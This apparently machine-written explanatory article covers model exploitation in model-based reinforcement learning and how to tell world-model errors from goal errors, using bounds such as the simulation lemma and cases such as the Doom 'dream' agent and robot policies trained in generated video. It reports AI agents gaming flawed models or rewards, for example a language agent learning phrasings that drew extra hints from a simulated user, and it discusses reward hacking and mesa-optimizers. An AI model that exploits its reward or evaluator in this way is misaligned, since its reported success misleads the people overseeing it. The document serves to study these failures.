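# Model exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning, and how to tell a wrong world model from a wrong goal

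## Planning with a learned model and the places an error can sit

In model-based reinforcement learning, a computer system learns to predict the results of its actions, then chooses actions by searching through those predictions. The learned predictor, or world model, lets the system test a plan without carrying it out. However, a search through thousands of plans tends to find those whose results the world model overestimates, so the chosen plan performs worse in reality than predicted. Researchers call this model exploitation. A second failure occurs when the predictions are right but the learned function that scores the outcomes differs from what the designers wanted. In both cases, the computed score rises while the real result stalls or falls, but the remedies differ, so it matters which failure has occurred.

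### The decision problem and its learned parts

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018) define in the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the environment is in some state and the system takes an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to the step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so the return of a sequence of steps is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy assigns actions to states, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

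Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup onto a marked spot and leave it standing. The state is the positions of the arm and the cup, an action is a motor command, and the transition function describes how the cup moves when pushed. The reward is 1 when the cup stands upright on the mark and 0 otherwise.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as this setting without its reward function, and a task as the setting without its transition function. A system can learn either missing function from data, and can get either one wrong. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the term "world model" in model-based reinforcement learning often means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. For tracing errors, it is better to keep the two apart. In the narrower sense, a world model only predicts consequences.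 The learned goal is whatever learned function scores those consequences, which may be a reward predictor, a model of human judgements, or a measure of distance to a picture of the desired result.

Many world models compress each observation into a vector, the latent state, and predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, rather than predicting camera images directly. Applying the model repeatedly to its own output gives a rollout, an imagined sequence of states. The learned goal is used to score the rollout, and the total is the plan's imagined return. The real return is the total score the same plan gets when carried out in the environment, under the intended goal.

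### Three ways to use a world model

The simplest planners sample action sequences and choose among them. In random shooting, as described in Janner's (2020) blog post *Model-based reinforcement learning*, the planner draws candidate sequences from a fixed distribution, runs each through the world model and keeps the most promising. The cross-entropy method repeats this several times, shifting the distribution towards the best sequences of the previous round. Such planners usually carry out only the first action, observe where it led, and plan again. Replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction because the next plan starts from a real state. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which improves its action sequences by following gradients, compared predicted with actual returns on a two-link pendulum swing-up task and found only small differences. The paper tentatively attributes this to the short prediction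 horizon and to replanning at every step.

When actions are discrete, as in board games, planners more often search a tree. Each branch is an action and each node is a predicted state, and the search mostly explores the branches that have scored well so far. AlphaZero uses the exact rules of the game to search, while its successor MuZero uses a learned model that predicts only the quantities needed for planning.

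The third use moves the search into training. The Dyna algorithm, which Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, cycles through fitting a world model, generating imagined experience from it and improving a policy on that experience. The Dreamer systems do the same with rollouts of latent states. The finished policy acts without search, so any adaptation to a mistake in the world model stays in the policy's parameters until somebody retrains it.

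### Model exploitation and the two errors behind a bad plan

Authors use "model exploitation" in a loose and a strict sense. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the loose one: a policy performs substantially worse in reality than the model predicted. Bhamidipaty and colleagues require a reversal of order. Write J(π) for the true expected return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its expected return under the world model, with the reward function held fixed. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

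Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′) while J(π′) > J(π).

The strict version is better for diagnosis. If a world model overstates the return of every plan by ten points, imagined returns are far from real ones, but the planner still picks the right plan. Errors do harm only when they differ enough between plans to change the ranking. The definition counts even slight reversals, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a graded version in which the plans' imagined returns and their real returns must both differ by more than a threshold ε.

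Their definition parallels the definition of reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022, in which the transition function is fixed and two reward functions rank two policies differently. World-model error is therefore a difference between predicted and actual consequences, while goal error is a difference between the scores that the learned goal and the intended goal give the same outcome.

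Suppose the robot arm chooses a fast push with a high score, and the cup ends up on the mark but lying on its side. Two different errors could produce this same push, score and outcome. There may be a world-model error, where the world model predicted an upright cup and the learned goal correctly gave that prediction the maximum score. Or there may be a goal error, where the world model correctly predicted a toppled cup but the learned goal gave it the maximum score because it was learned from pictures in which every cup on the mark was standing.

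Value estimates are a third place for error. A planner usually runs its world model for only H steps, its horizon, and then adds a learned estimate V of the remaining reward, so a plan's score is r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴV(s_H), where s_H is the last predicted state. In Moerland and colleagues' equations, value is an expectation over both future rewards and future transitions, so it depends on both the goal and the world. If V is too high for a cup sliding quickly towards the mark, the training data may have contained no toppled cups, or the learned goal may have rewarded them. The network may also fit its training targets badly even though the rewards and transitions behind them are sound. Some systems train the whole model only to predict cumulative reward, without requiring its internal states to match real ones. Janner calls these value-equivalent models, and they give no plain prediction of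 the next state that an observer could check.

### The selection effect

Any of these errors can cause trouble even if it is unbiased. Suppose N plans have the same real return, and the planner's score for each is that return plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each score is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the most positive error. The chosen plan's score therefore exceeds its real return, on average, by s times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

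That maximum equals N∫xφ(x)Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹dx, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and the integral has to be evaluated numerically. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 draws the integral is about 3.24, which is consistent with the values in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) of 3.04 for 500 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. So when a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, the predicted return of the plan it picks is on average about 3.2s higher than the actual return. This gap keeps growing as the planner compares more plans, though slowly.

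Decision analysts know this as the optimizer's curse. In a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) tabulate the expected disappointment from choosing among three options with errors of size 1. It is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values lie one unit apart, and 0.07 when they lie three units apart. Clear differences between options reduce this disappointment, but a planner that keeps refining its best candidates tends to lose this benefit because it ends up comparing plans of nearly equal merit.

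Candidate action sequences are rarely independent in practice. Two that differ only in the last step share most of their errors, so a thousand such variants give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a large overestimate. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) makes this precise for normal errors. How far the selected estimate lies above the truth depends on how much the candidates' errors can vary relative to one another, and the number of candidates can be a very misleading guide. In the paper's numerical example, which uses 2,981 independent, unbiased estimates, each with a standard error of 0.10, the selected estimate is on average 0.354 above the truth. Repeating the whole procedure on new data almost never selects the same candidate, yet the reported value varies by only about 0.033. Similar values from repeated searches are therefore poor evidence that an imagined return is accurate.

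Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. The models wrote four candidates at a time, and a rewrite was kept if it scored better on a small set of test items. The final version's score on those items exceeded its accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The noise came from the small test set and not from a world model, but the arithmetic of selection is the same whatever the source of the noise.

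The source of an error makes no difference inside a planner either. If each plan's score contains a goal error with standard deviation 3 and an independent world-model error with standard deviation 4, the variances add, so the total error has standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5. The highest score among 100 plans is then 12.5 points too high on average. Swapping the two standard deviations changes neither result, because the planner's scores contain only the sum of the two errors.

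So far, heavier selection has only failed to raise the real return. If the plans differ in real merit, and merit and error are independent and normally distributed, heavier selection raises the real return, though by less than it raises the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) derives this for a learned reward that equals the true reward plus noise. In the paper's experiments, the true reward eventually fell, so at least one of these assumptions did not hold.

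Either of two kinds of error can make true reward fall as selection on the estimated score gets stronger. The first is heavy-tailed error, such as error that follows a power law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that pushing the score higher can then lead to worse results. The second is error whose size varies between candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers normal errors whose spread depends on the candidate's true reward. It proves that as the number of candidates grows, the true reward of the highest-scoring one tends to the level at which the spread is largest. If that level is below average, selecting from many candidates does worse than picking at random.

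World models are prone to this second problem because they are least accurate where data are scarce. Suppose a planner scores 50 familiar plans with errors of size 1, and 50 unfamiliar plans with errors of size 3 that are really 2 points worse. The best familiar score will be about 2.25 above the familiar plans' true value. The best unfamiliar score will be about 3 × 2.25 − 2 = 4.75 above that value, so the planner will nearly always choose one of the worse, unfamiliar plans. Longer rollouts worsen the problem because small errors accumulate from step to step.

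### What more data can repair

When a plan exploits an error in the world model, carrying it out produces evidence against the model. For example, the robot arm pushes a cup fast and the cup topples, which the model did not predict. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting more real data and retraining whenever the planner exploits an inaccurate model. A goal error produces no such evidence, because in that case the model correctly predicted that the cup would topple. More pushes would improve the predictions but leave the scoring unchanged, so the system still needs someone to judge that a toppled cup is a failure.

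In the example with errors of size 3 and 4, unlimited data about the environment would remove the larger error and leave the smaller:

| Plans compared | Excess promise, both errors (s = 5) | Excess promise, goal error only (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 9.7 |

However, when the environment itself provides the intended reward, as a video game provides a score, the same recorded steps also correct the reward predictor. The asymmetry appears when the intended goal reaches the system only through labels, examples or a designer's formula.

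A better world model can make behaviour worse when the goal is wrong. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans the room well as long as its world model wrongly predicts that cleaned-up dirt ceases to exist. An engineer who assumed that every failure came from the world model would correct this prediction, and the robot would stop cleaning.

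That paper is mainly about networks in which no engineer has built a planner. Training selects a network's parameters by how well its outputs score, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that this could produce a network that runs an internal search guided by its own objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Since training tests only the outputs, any internal objective that gives good results on the training tasks can survive. If every door in the training mazes is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects separates them. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun later failed in much this way. Even without such a coincidence, the network has to represent the objective in its parameters and may do so only approximately, which leaves it with a slightly wrong learned goal. Its internal predictions of consequences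 can also be wrong, and it has no separately trained reward function or transition function to inspect.

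## Recorded cases of planners exploiting learned models

Control researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s and called it model bias. Jeff Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, noted that the simplest way to use a learned model is to assume it is correct and compute the best controller for it. Schneider's controller instead accounted for the model's uncertainty to avoid catastrophic failures during learning. In 2011 Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen addressed the same problem with PILCO, which learns a probability distribution over transition functions rather than a single one. It scores a policy by its average result over that distribution, so a policy that works under only one possible transition function scores poorly.

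The phrase "model exploitation" came later than "model bias" and refers to what an optimiser does with a model's fault rather than to the fault itself. The newer phrase fits better because a planner can overrate its chosen plan even when the model's errors average out to zero. *Dream-MPC* credits its description of the problem to a 2018 paper by Clavera and colleagues.

### The Doom dream

In the best-known case, from *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for a scenario of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The agent earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The scenario counts as solved when the agent averages more than 750 points.

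The training data came from 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the action and its own memory. It also learned to predict whether the player would die in the next frame. A controller with only 1,088 parameters was then trained entirely on these predictions instead of the real game, using an evolutionary algorithm that favoured parameters that kept the player alive longest.

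In early experiments, the controller's movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the movements put it out, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why training could find this trick. Some movements led to states far from the recorded games, where the predictions were wrong. The controller also received the predictor's internal memory as an input, like a player who can read the game engine's variables, and this made it easier to steer the memory towards harmless futures.

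To fix this, they made the dream less predictable. The predictor assigns probabilities to several possible futures, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it does not. A temperature setting controls how randomly the program picks among them. The table gives average survival in time steps for agents trained at each temperature, with real scores averaged over 100 games.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score | Imagined minus real |
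|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

A random policy scored 210, and the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820. Raising the temperature from 0.50 to 1.15 cut the imagined score by more than half and multiplied the real score by more than five. The agent with the highest imagined score did no better than random play in the real environment.

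The largest gap in the table, at a temperature of 0.10, is not the best example of exploitation, because the agent needed no trick to benefit from a badly wrong model. The predictor never switched to a future in which monsters fire, whatever the agent did, so nearly every policy got the maximum score and evolution had almost nothing to select on. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a good policy. At 1.30 the imagined and real scores almost agree, yet the agent did worse in the real game than the one trained at 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that too much randomness makes the dream too hard to learn in.

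The reward in this case was known exactly, since it only counted time steps. The network did predict the player's death, but whether a fireball kills the player is a fact about the game, not about what the designers wanted, so the error was in the world model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, accordingly lists the Doom agent under weaknesses of the environment rather than flaws of the objective.

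That distinction is less firm elsewhere in the catalogue. In one case, agents learning to fight in StarCraft II left the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's competent built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues count this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers responded by changing the boundary. They add that it would count as reward hacking if the researchers had instead penalised the behaviour in the reward.

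### A ball through the bottom of a cup

In the Doom case, a policy learned to exploit the model during training. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) found that a planner searching afresh at every step can also exploit a model. They trained networks to predict the motion of five simulated systems, using 500 recorded episodes that ranged from random movement to expert performance. A sampling planner then used each network to choose actions.

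In one task, the planner had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. A common failure was a plan that moved the ball up through the cup's solid bottom. The network correctly predicted collisions between the ball and cup when given recorded actions. Only the planner's search found actions for which the network predicted that the ball would pass through. On a harder task with a simulated humanoid, the planner found actions for which the model predicted that the body would float in mid-air. These failures occurred even though the planner averaged its scores over an ensemble of networks.

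Lutter and colleagues measured the problem by subtracting the reward the planner obtained from the reward it had predicted. With the learned models, the planner often overestimated the reward, and on the humanoid it did so at almost every time step. On the other four tasks the most common difference was zero, but overestimates were more frequent on tasks in which two moving bodies touch, including ball-in-cup. The same planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator as its model.

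This gap is unusually easy to interpret because the reward was a hand-written function of the distance to the goal, and the planner added no value estimate at the end of its horizon. The comparison with the true simulator also rules out the planner as the main source of the optimism, which leaves the world model.

With a learned goal, the same gap between predicted and real scores would be ambiguous, because a plan's score combines the errors of the world model and the goal without separating them. If the learned goal also scores the real outcome, its error can cancel out. For example, if it overrates both the imagined and the real outcome by 5 points, a robot with a perfect world model and a wrong goal would show no gap.

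Ordinary prediction error is a poor substitute for the gap between predicted and actual reward. On the ball-in-cup task, Lutter and colleagues got high reward only from models that predicted in coarse time steps, although these had about ten times the squared error of models with finer steps. For planning, the model has to predict that the ball bounces off the cup, but not exactly where it goes afterward.

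### Robot policies trained in generated video

In recent robotics work, the world model generates video instead of vectors of 64 numbers. It takes the robot's movements as input and produces the frames that should follow. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into those movements.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, trained policies in generated video of tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. In the first stage of training, the success rate in the generated video could keep climbing while the rate in the true environment lagged behind. The reward was not known exactly but came from a small learned classifier that judged from each generated frame whether the robot had succeeded. The generator may have drawn grasps that would have failed in the true environment, or the classifier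 may have judged frames that showed a failure to be successes. The gap between the two success rates is not enough to tell which happened.

Jiang and colleagues then ran the partly trained policy in the true environment, collected 1,000 episodes and used them to retrain the generator. After that, the two success curves moved closer together. If the classifier stayed the same, much of the gap must have come from the generator's video.

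The final success rates also suggest that the model was weakest in the states the policy had moved into during training. With 1,500 episodes from the original policy, success averaged 75.8% over two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 more from that policy raised the average to only 77.5%, while adding 1,000 from the partly trained policy instead raised it to 82.5%.

Training in the model still helped despite the exploitation. Across four groups of tasks, the average success rate rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, while training in the true environment with the same number of real episodes reached 44.6%. On a real Franka arm, the success rate over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%.

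A separate group's results also suggest that video quality limits how much a policy can improve. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compared three video models on one group of LIBERO tasks, with a vision-language model supplying the reward. Training in the least faithful video model improved the policy's success rate by 0.8%, while training in the two better ones improved it by 13.8% and 33.4%. The reward was learned here too, but the gains rose with the quality of the world model.

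*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) is harder to interpret because one network supplies both the world model and the reward. Its video model predicts frames and, through an added reward head, whether the robot has succeeded. After training, success ranged from 91.9% to 100% on the simulated LIBERO tasks, but was 36.7% and 40.0% in the two physical-robot results. The training curves for the real-robot tasks show success rates inside the world model, not on the physical robot. If they exceed the physical results, the cause could be an error in the predicted frames, the reward head, or the internal representation that both share.

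Using human judges can remove the learned reward from the comparison. *ViTacWorld* (2026) paired 600 real robot runs with imagined runs that started from the same observations, and one person judged both by the same success criteria. Imagined and real success rates differed by an average of 12.33 percentage points. Some of this difference is due to chance, because each rate is based on only 50 runs. If the paired runs were independent and succeeded about half the time, chance would produce an average difference of about 8 points. Starting both runs from the same observation should reduce the difference due to chance, so the world model probably accounts for much of the rest.

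*DreamTrue* (2026) also reports the direction of the error, which was toward overestimating success. People judged videos generated from 240 recorded action sequences, and the researchers compared these judgments with the results in a physics simulator. A baseline world model often showed completed tasks after grasps that had failed. The line fitted to its results gives a predicted success rate of 8.7% for a policy that never succeeds and almost no overestimate for one that always succeeds. Extra training to make the video follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

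Neither comparison involved a policy trained against the world model under test, so both measure the errors present before any optimisation. A world model that turns failed grasps into successes is easy to exploit, since a policy trained inside it earns reward for grasps that do not work. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to prevent this with a second model that rates how reliable each imagined rollout is, so that unreliable ones count for less in training.

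### Language agents and simulated users

A language model being trained as a customer-service agent needs users to talk to, and a second language model can play them. The simulated user is then part of the environment, and the agent can learn to exploit it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on this. Each task starts with a request and a database, such as a shop's orders. The agent talks to the simulated user and changes the database, and a program compares the result with a stored target. The comparison is exact, so the reward is known.

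The researchers trained two agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. For one agent, they set the user's temperature to 0.1, which made its replies very predictable, and for the other they set it to 1.0. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards during training. But on a separate benchmark, where GPT-4.1 played the user, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The agent trained with the more varied user held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it.

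When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user on the same benchmark, the first agent's score did not fall. Simply overfitting to the training tasks would have hurt the agent with either user, so it had probably adapted to one user's habits. *LOGIGEN* suggests that it learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies. As in the Doom dream, the more predictable simulation led to a higher score inside the simulation and worse transfer. But GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user, so the experiment shows a failure to transfer between two simulations and does not test how the agents would do with people.

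Other projects use language models to simulate the whole environment, including the results of the agent's actions. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven frontier models in this role in *EnvSimBench* and found that they were much less accurate when an action changed the environment's state than when it did not. Such errors corrupt the agent's reward even if the scoring rule is sound.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses language models both to simulate the environment and to grade the agent, with one prompt for the environment's reply and another for a reward of 0 or 1. If an agent in such a system succeeded more often in simulation than in the real environment, the simulator might have invented a result or the grader might have accepted a bad one, and the gap alone would not show which.

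### A case with almost no gap

*Dream-MPC* provides the main counterexample. It found small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum task, using three training seeds with ten episodes each. Because the reward model and the world model were both learned, a large difference would not have shown which was at fault, but a small one is evidence that both were accurate, unless their errors cancelled out.

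The paper's explanation, a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step, is plausible but untested, because the measurement did not vary either. The planner also searches very little, and gaps tend to widen with more search. The measurement appears to come from the version built on Dreamer, which starts from five action sequences proposed by the trained policy and improves each one once. This takes 75 world-model predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an earlier planner that samples and refines a thousand sequences. Plans that stay close to the policy's usual actions also rarely reach states the model has not seen.

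Acrobot is a lenient test in another way. The Dreamer version averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for highly successful behaviour. The paper warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

The same paper did find substantial errors, this time in the value estimates, on a much harder task in which a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions has to run. TD-MPC2, one of the systems the paper builds on, overestimated values early in training and underestimated them by the end. With the related system BMPC, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns, whichever planner chose the actions.

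## How reward and transition errors grow with the planning horizon

*Dream-MPC* suggested that a short horizon helped keep predicted and actual returns close, and the simulation lemma provides theoretical support for this. The lemma bounds the gap between a plan's imagined and real returns using the single-step errors of the learned parts, with one term for errors in the reward and another for errors in the world model. The two terms grow at different rates as the planner looks further ahead, so the rate at which the gap widens may seem to show which part caused a failure.

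### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh proved the lemma for an exploration algorithm in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They needed to know how often a system must try each action in a state before it can rely on returns computed from its own estimates. Their version gives the accuracy that every estimated probability and reward must reach. Later versions bound the error in the return directly. The version below comes from *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

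Let e_r be the largest difference between the learned and intended rewards over all states and actions. Let e_p be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, also over all states and actions. The total variation distance between two distributions is the most that their probabilities for any event differ. If a push topples the cup 5% of the time and the world model predicts 4%, the probabilities for that event differ by 0.01. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and there is no discount.

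The derivation works backwards from the end of the plan. On the last step only the reward can be wrong, so the error is at most e_r. With k steps left, the immediate reward again adds at most e_r. The world model may also assign up to e_p of the probability to the wrong next states. Since the remaining k − 1 steps can pay anything from 0 to (k − 1)R in total, this adds at most (k − 1)R·e_p. The rest is the error already computed for k − 1 steps. If D_k is the largest possible error with k steps left, then

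D_k ≤ e_r + (k − 1)R·e_p + D_{k−1}.

Adding this up over all H steps gives

|real return − imagined return| ≤ H·e_r + ½H(H − 1)·R·e_p.

With e_r = e_p = 0.01 and R = 1, the reward term over 4 steps is 0.04 and the transition term is (3 + 2 + 1) × 0.01 = 0.06. Over 12 steps, they are 0.12 and 0.66. Tripling the horizon triples the reward term but multiplies the transition term by 11, because a transition error can affect every later step, whereas a reward error counts only once.

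Both e_r and e_p are maxima over all states and actions, so the bound holds even for a plan that the planner chose because of model errors. An average error measured on recorded data does not guarantee this. If the planner finds the best plan under its learned reward and transition models, that plan falls short of the truly best plan by at most twice the bound, because the planner may underestimate the truly best plan and overestimate the one it picks, each by up to the bound.

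Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the formula overstates the possible error at long horizons because it counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. They instead track the overlap between the real and imagined distributions of states. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e_p of that overlap, so at least (1 − e_p)ᵗ remains after t steps. With exact rewards and R = 1, the largest possible error is then H − (1 − (1 − e_p)ᴴ)/e_p. The error reaches this limit, for example, when the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step but the world model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of getting permanently stuck in a state with no reward.

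| Horizon | Reward term | Transition term | Largest possible transition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4,995 | 900 |

At 1,000 steps the transition term is about five times the total reward available. But the imagined run has almost certainly reached the wrong state by then, so the largest possible effect grows by only about one point with each additional step. The worst case therefore grows quadratically only while the horizon is short compared with 1/e_p, which is 100 steps here.

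### Why the shape of the curve does not identify the error

Plotting the gap between imagined and real return against the horizon cannot by itself show whether the goal or the world model is wrong, because either error can produce a straight line or a curve that bends upwards. The lemma's upper limit is a straight line for errors in the goal and an upward curve for errors in the world model, but the actual gap can have a different shape as long as it stays below that limit.

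Suppose the world model is perfect and the learned reward is exact on the first step, but its error grows by 0.01 with each further step as the plan reaches less familiar states. The total error is 0.06 after 4 steps and 0.66 after 12, the same as for the transition term above. This is consistent with the lemma, because the largest single reward error over 12 steps is 0.11, which gives an upper bound of 12 × 0.11 = 1.32 on the total.

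World-model error can also grow linearly with the horizon. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses systems that simulate a course of action and score only the final outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error is at most e_eval + min(1, H·e_sim), where e_eval is the scoring error and e_sim is the transition error per step. If both are 0.01, the scoring error stays at 0.01 for any horizon, while the transition part is 0.04 at 4 steps and 0.12 at 12, the same figures that the simulation lemma gives for a reward error. This bound would apply to a robot arm scored only on where the cup ends up.

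Error growth also depends on whether the environment and policy together shrink or enlarge existing errors. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) studies continuous states and measures world-model error as a distance, such as how many millimetres the predicted cup is from the real one. If the environment and policy together halve this distance at every step, old errors fade, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the world-model term in the paper's bound by about 12. In the discounted form of the simulation lemma, the same change multiplies that term by 110. For cases where each step enlarges the distance, *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives a bound that can grow exponentially with the horizon.

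The bounds are also a poor guide to the size of a typical error. Timor and colleagues compared their bound with the actual gap in 525 small test problems. The bound held in every one, and in a few the gap nearly reached it. But the median bound was about 29 times too high in one group of problems and 286 times too high in the other.

One reason for such looseness is that a model can recover from a mistake. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a simple game in which a spaceship shoots at targets with moving bullseyes. The world model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. One model with the lowest possible one-step error predicts a slightly wrong bullseye, takes that unfamiliar image as its next input and makes further errors, until whole targets disappear. Another model makes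 the same errors on real images but predicts sensible images again after a wrong one. Only the second is useful for planning, although both would score the same on a test of one-step prediction on real images.

### Almost every imperfect world model reverses some pair of policies

Even a tight bound on the error in the return does not guarantee that the planner ranks plans correctly. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small transition error can reverse the ranking of two actions. They also prove that a world model with the largest possible total variation error can still give every policy its exact value, for instance if the states it confuses all give the same reward.

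*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by pairs of policies that the world model and the environment rank in opposite orders. It also shows that such pairs are nearly unavoidable. Its main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities. On such a set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does, or unless the model or the environment gives them all the same return. The result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, so restricting the planner to good policies doesn't prevent exploitation.

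The proof compares the gradients of the real return J and the imagined return Ĵ with respect to a policy's action probabilities. Each gradient points in the direction in which its return rises fastest. Suppose the gradient of J is (1, 0) and that of Ĵ is (1, 0.1), which is almost the same direction. A small move along (−0.05, 1) lowers J at a rate of 0.05 and raises Ĵ at the same rate, so the policies before and after the move are a reversed pair.

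Such a move is impossible only where the two gradients point in the same direction. In a finite environment, each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients point in the same direction throughout one small region, they do so everywhere, and the two rankings are identical. The argument depends only on the two return functions, so it also applies to reward hacking.

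Two rankings that differ must either reverse some pair or disagree only about ties, and the theorem rules out the second possibility. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the reversal may be tiny and the planner may never encounter it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a planner that compares a fixed, finite list of plans. For finite sets, the paper leaves open which conditions allow a world model to rank differently from the environment without reversing any pair. In one of its examples, with three policies, every possible world model ranks them correctly.

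### A safe horizon

A designer can more usefully ask how far a planner can look ahead before large reversals become possible. In the paper's graded definition, a reversal counts only if the two policies' returns differ by more than a tolerance ε, both in imagination and in reality. Such a reversal requires the world model's estimate of at least one policy's return to be off by more than ε. If Lobel and Parr's bound rules out an error that large, it also rules out the reversal.

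For rewards between 0 and 1 and a transition error e_p, this gives the safe horizon

H(ε, e_p) = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/e_p)].

Horizon here means the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps. If the tolerance is 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the formula for the safe horizon reduces to 1 + 1/√e_p, where e_p is the transition error. The safe horizon is 11 steps when the transition error is 0.01 and 101 steps when it is 0.0001, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 makes the safe horizon about nine times as long.

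The formula is exact for the worst case. An example is a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and offers two actions, one that is safe and one that leads to a worthless state with probability e_p. If the world model swaps the two actions, any horizon longer than the safe horizon allows a reversal larger than ε.

In ordinary cases, the largest reversal can be much smaller than the worst-case formula allows. The paper also works through three-state examples with a discount factor of 0.9 and policies that differ only in how often they choose one of two actions. In one example, the transition error is 0.81 and the largest reversal is 0.66, compared with a worst case of 8.79. In another, the transition error is smaller, at 0.64, but the largest reversal is 4.35. So the size of the transition error is a poor guide even to which of two world models is more dangerous.

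These results assume finitely many states and actions, and total variation distance can treat a small physical error as a large one. If a robot's world model predicts with certainty that a cup will stop one millimetre from where it really stops, the predicted and true distributions do not overlap, so e_p is 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then only two steps, even if the millimetre is harmless. The formula also assumes that the reward is exact. A short horizon offers no comparable protection against goal error, since a wrong reward can reverse the ranking of two one-step plans.

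### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

The safe horizon treats the transition error as given, but in practice that error depends on how much data the system has collected. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) asked which discount factor a planner should use when its world model comes from n samples of each action in each state. The planner may use a lower discount factor γ than the one that defines the task.

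Their bound on the loss has two parts. The first comes from ignoring distant rewards and shrinks to zero as γ approaches the task's own discount factor. The second comes from errors in the estimated transitions. It falls in proportion to 1/√n but grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)², so with little data an intermediate γ gives the lowest bound.

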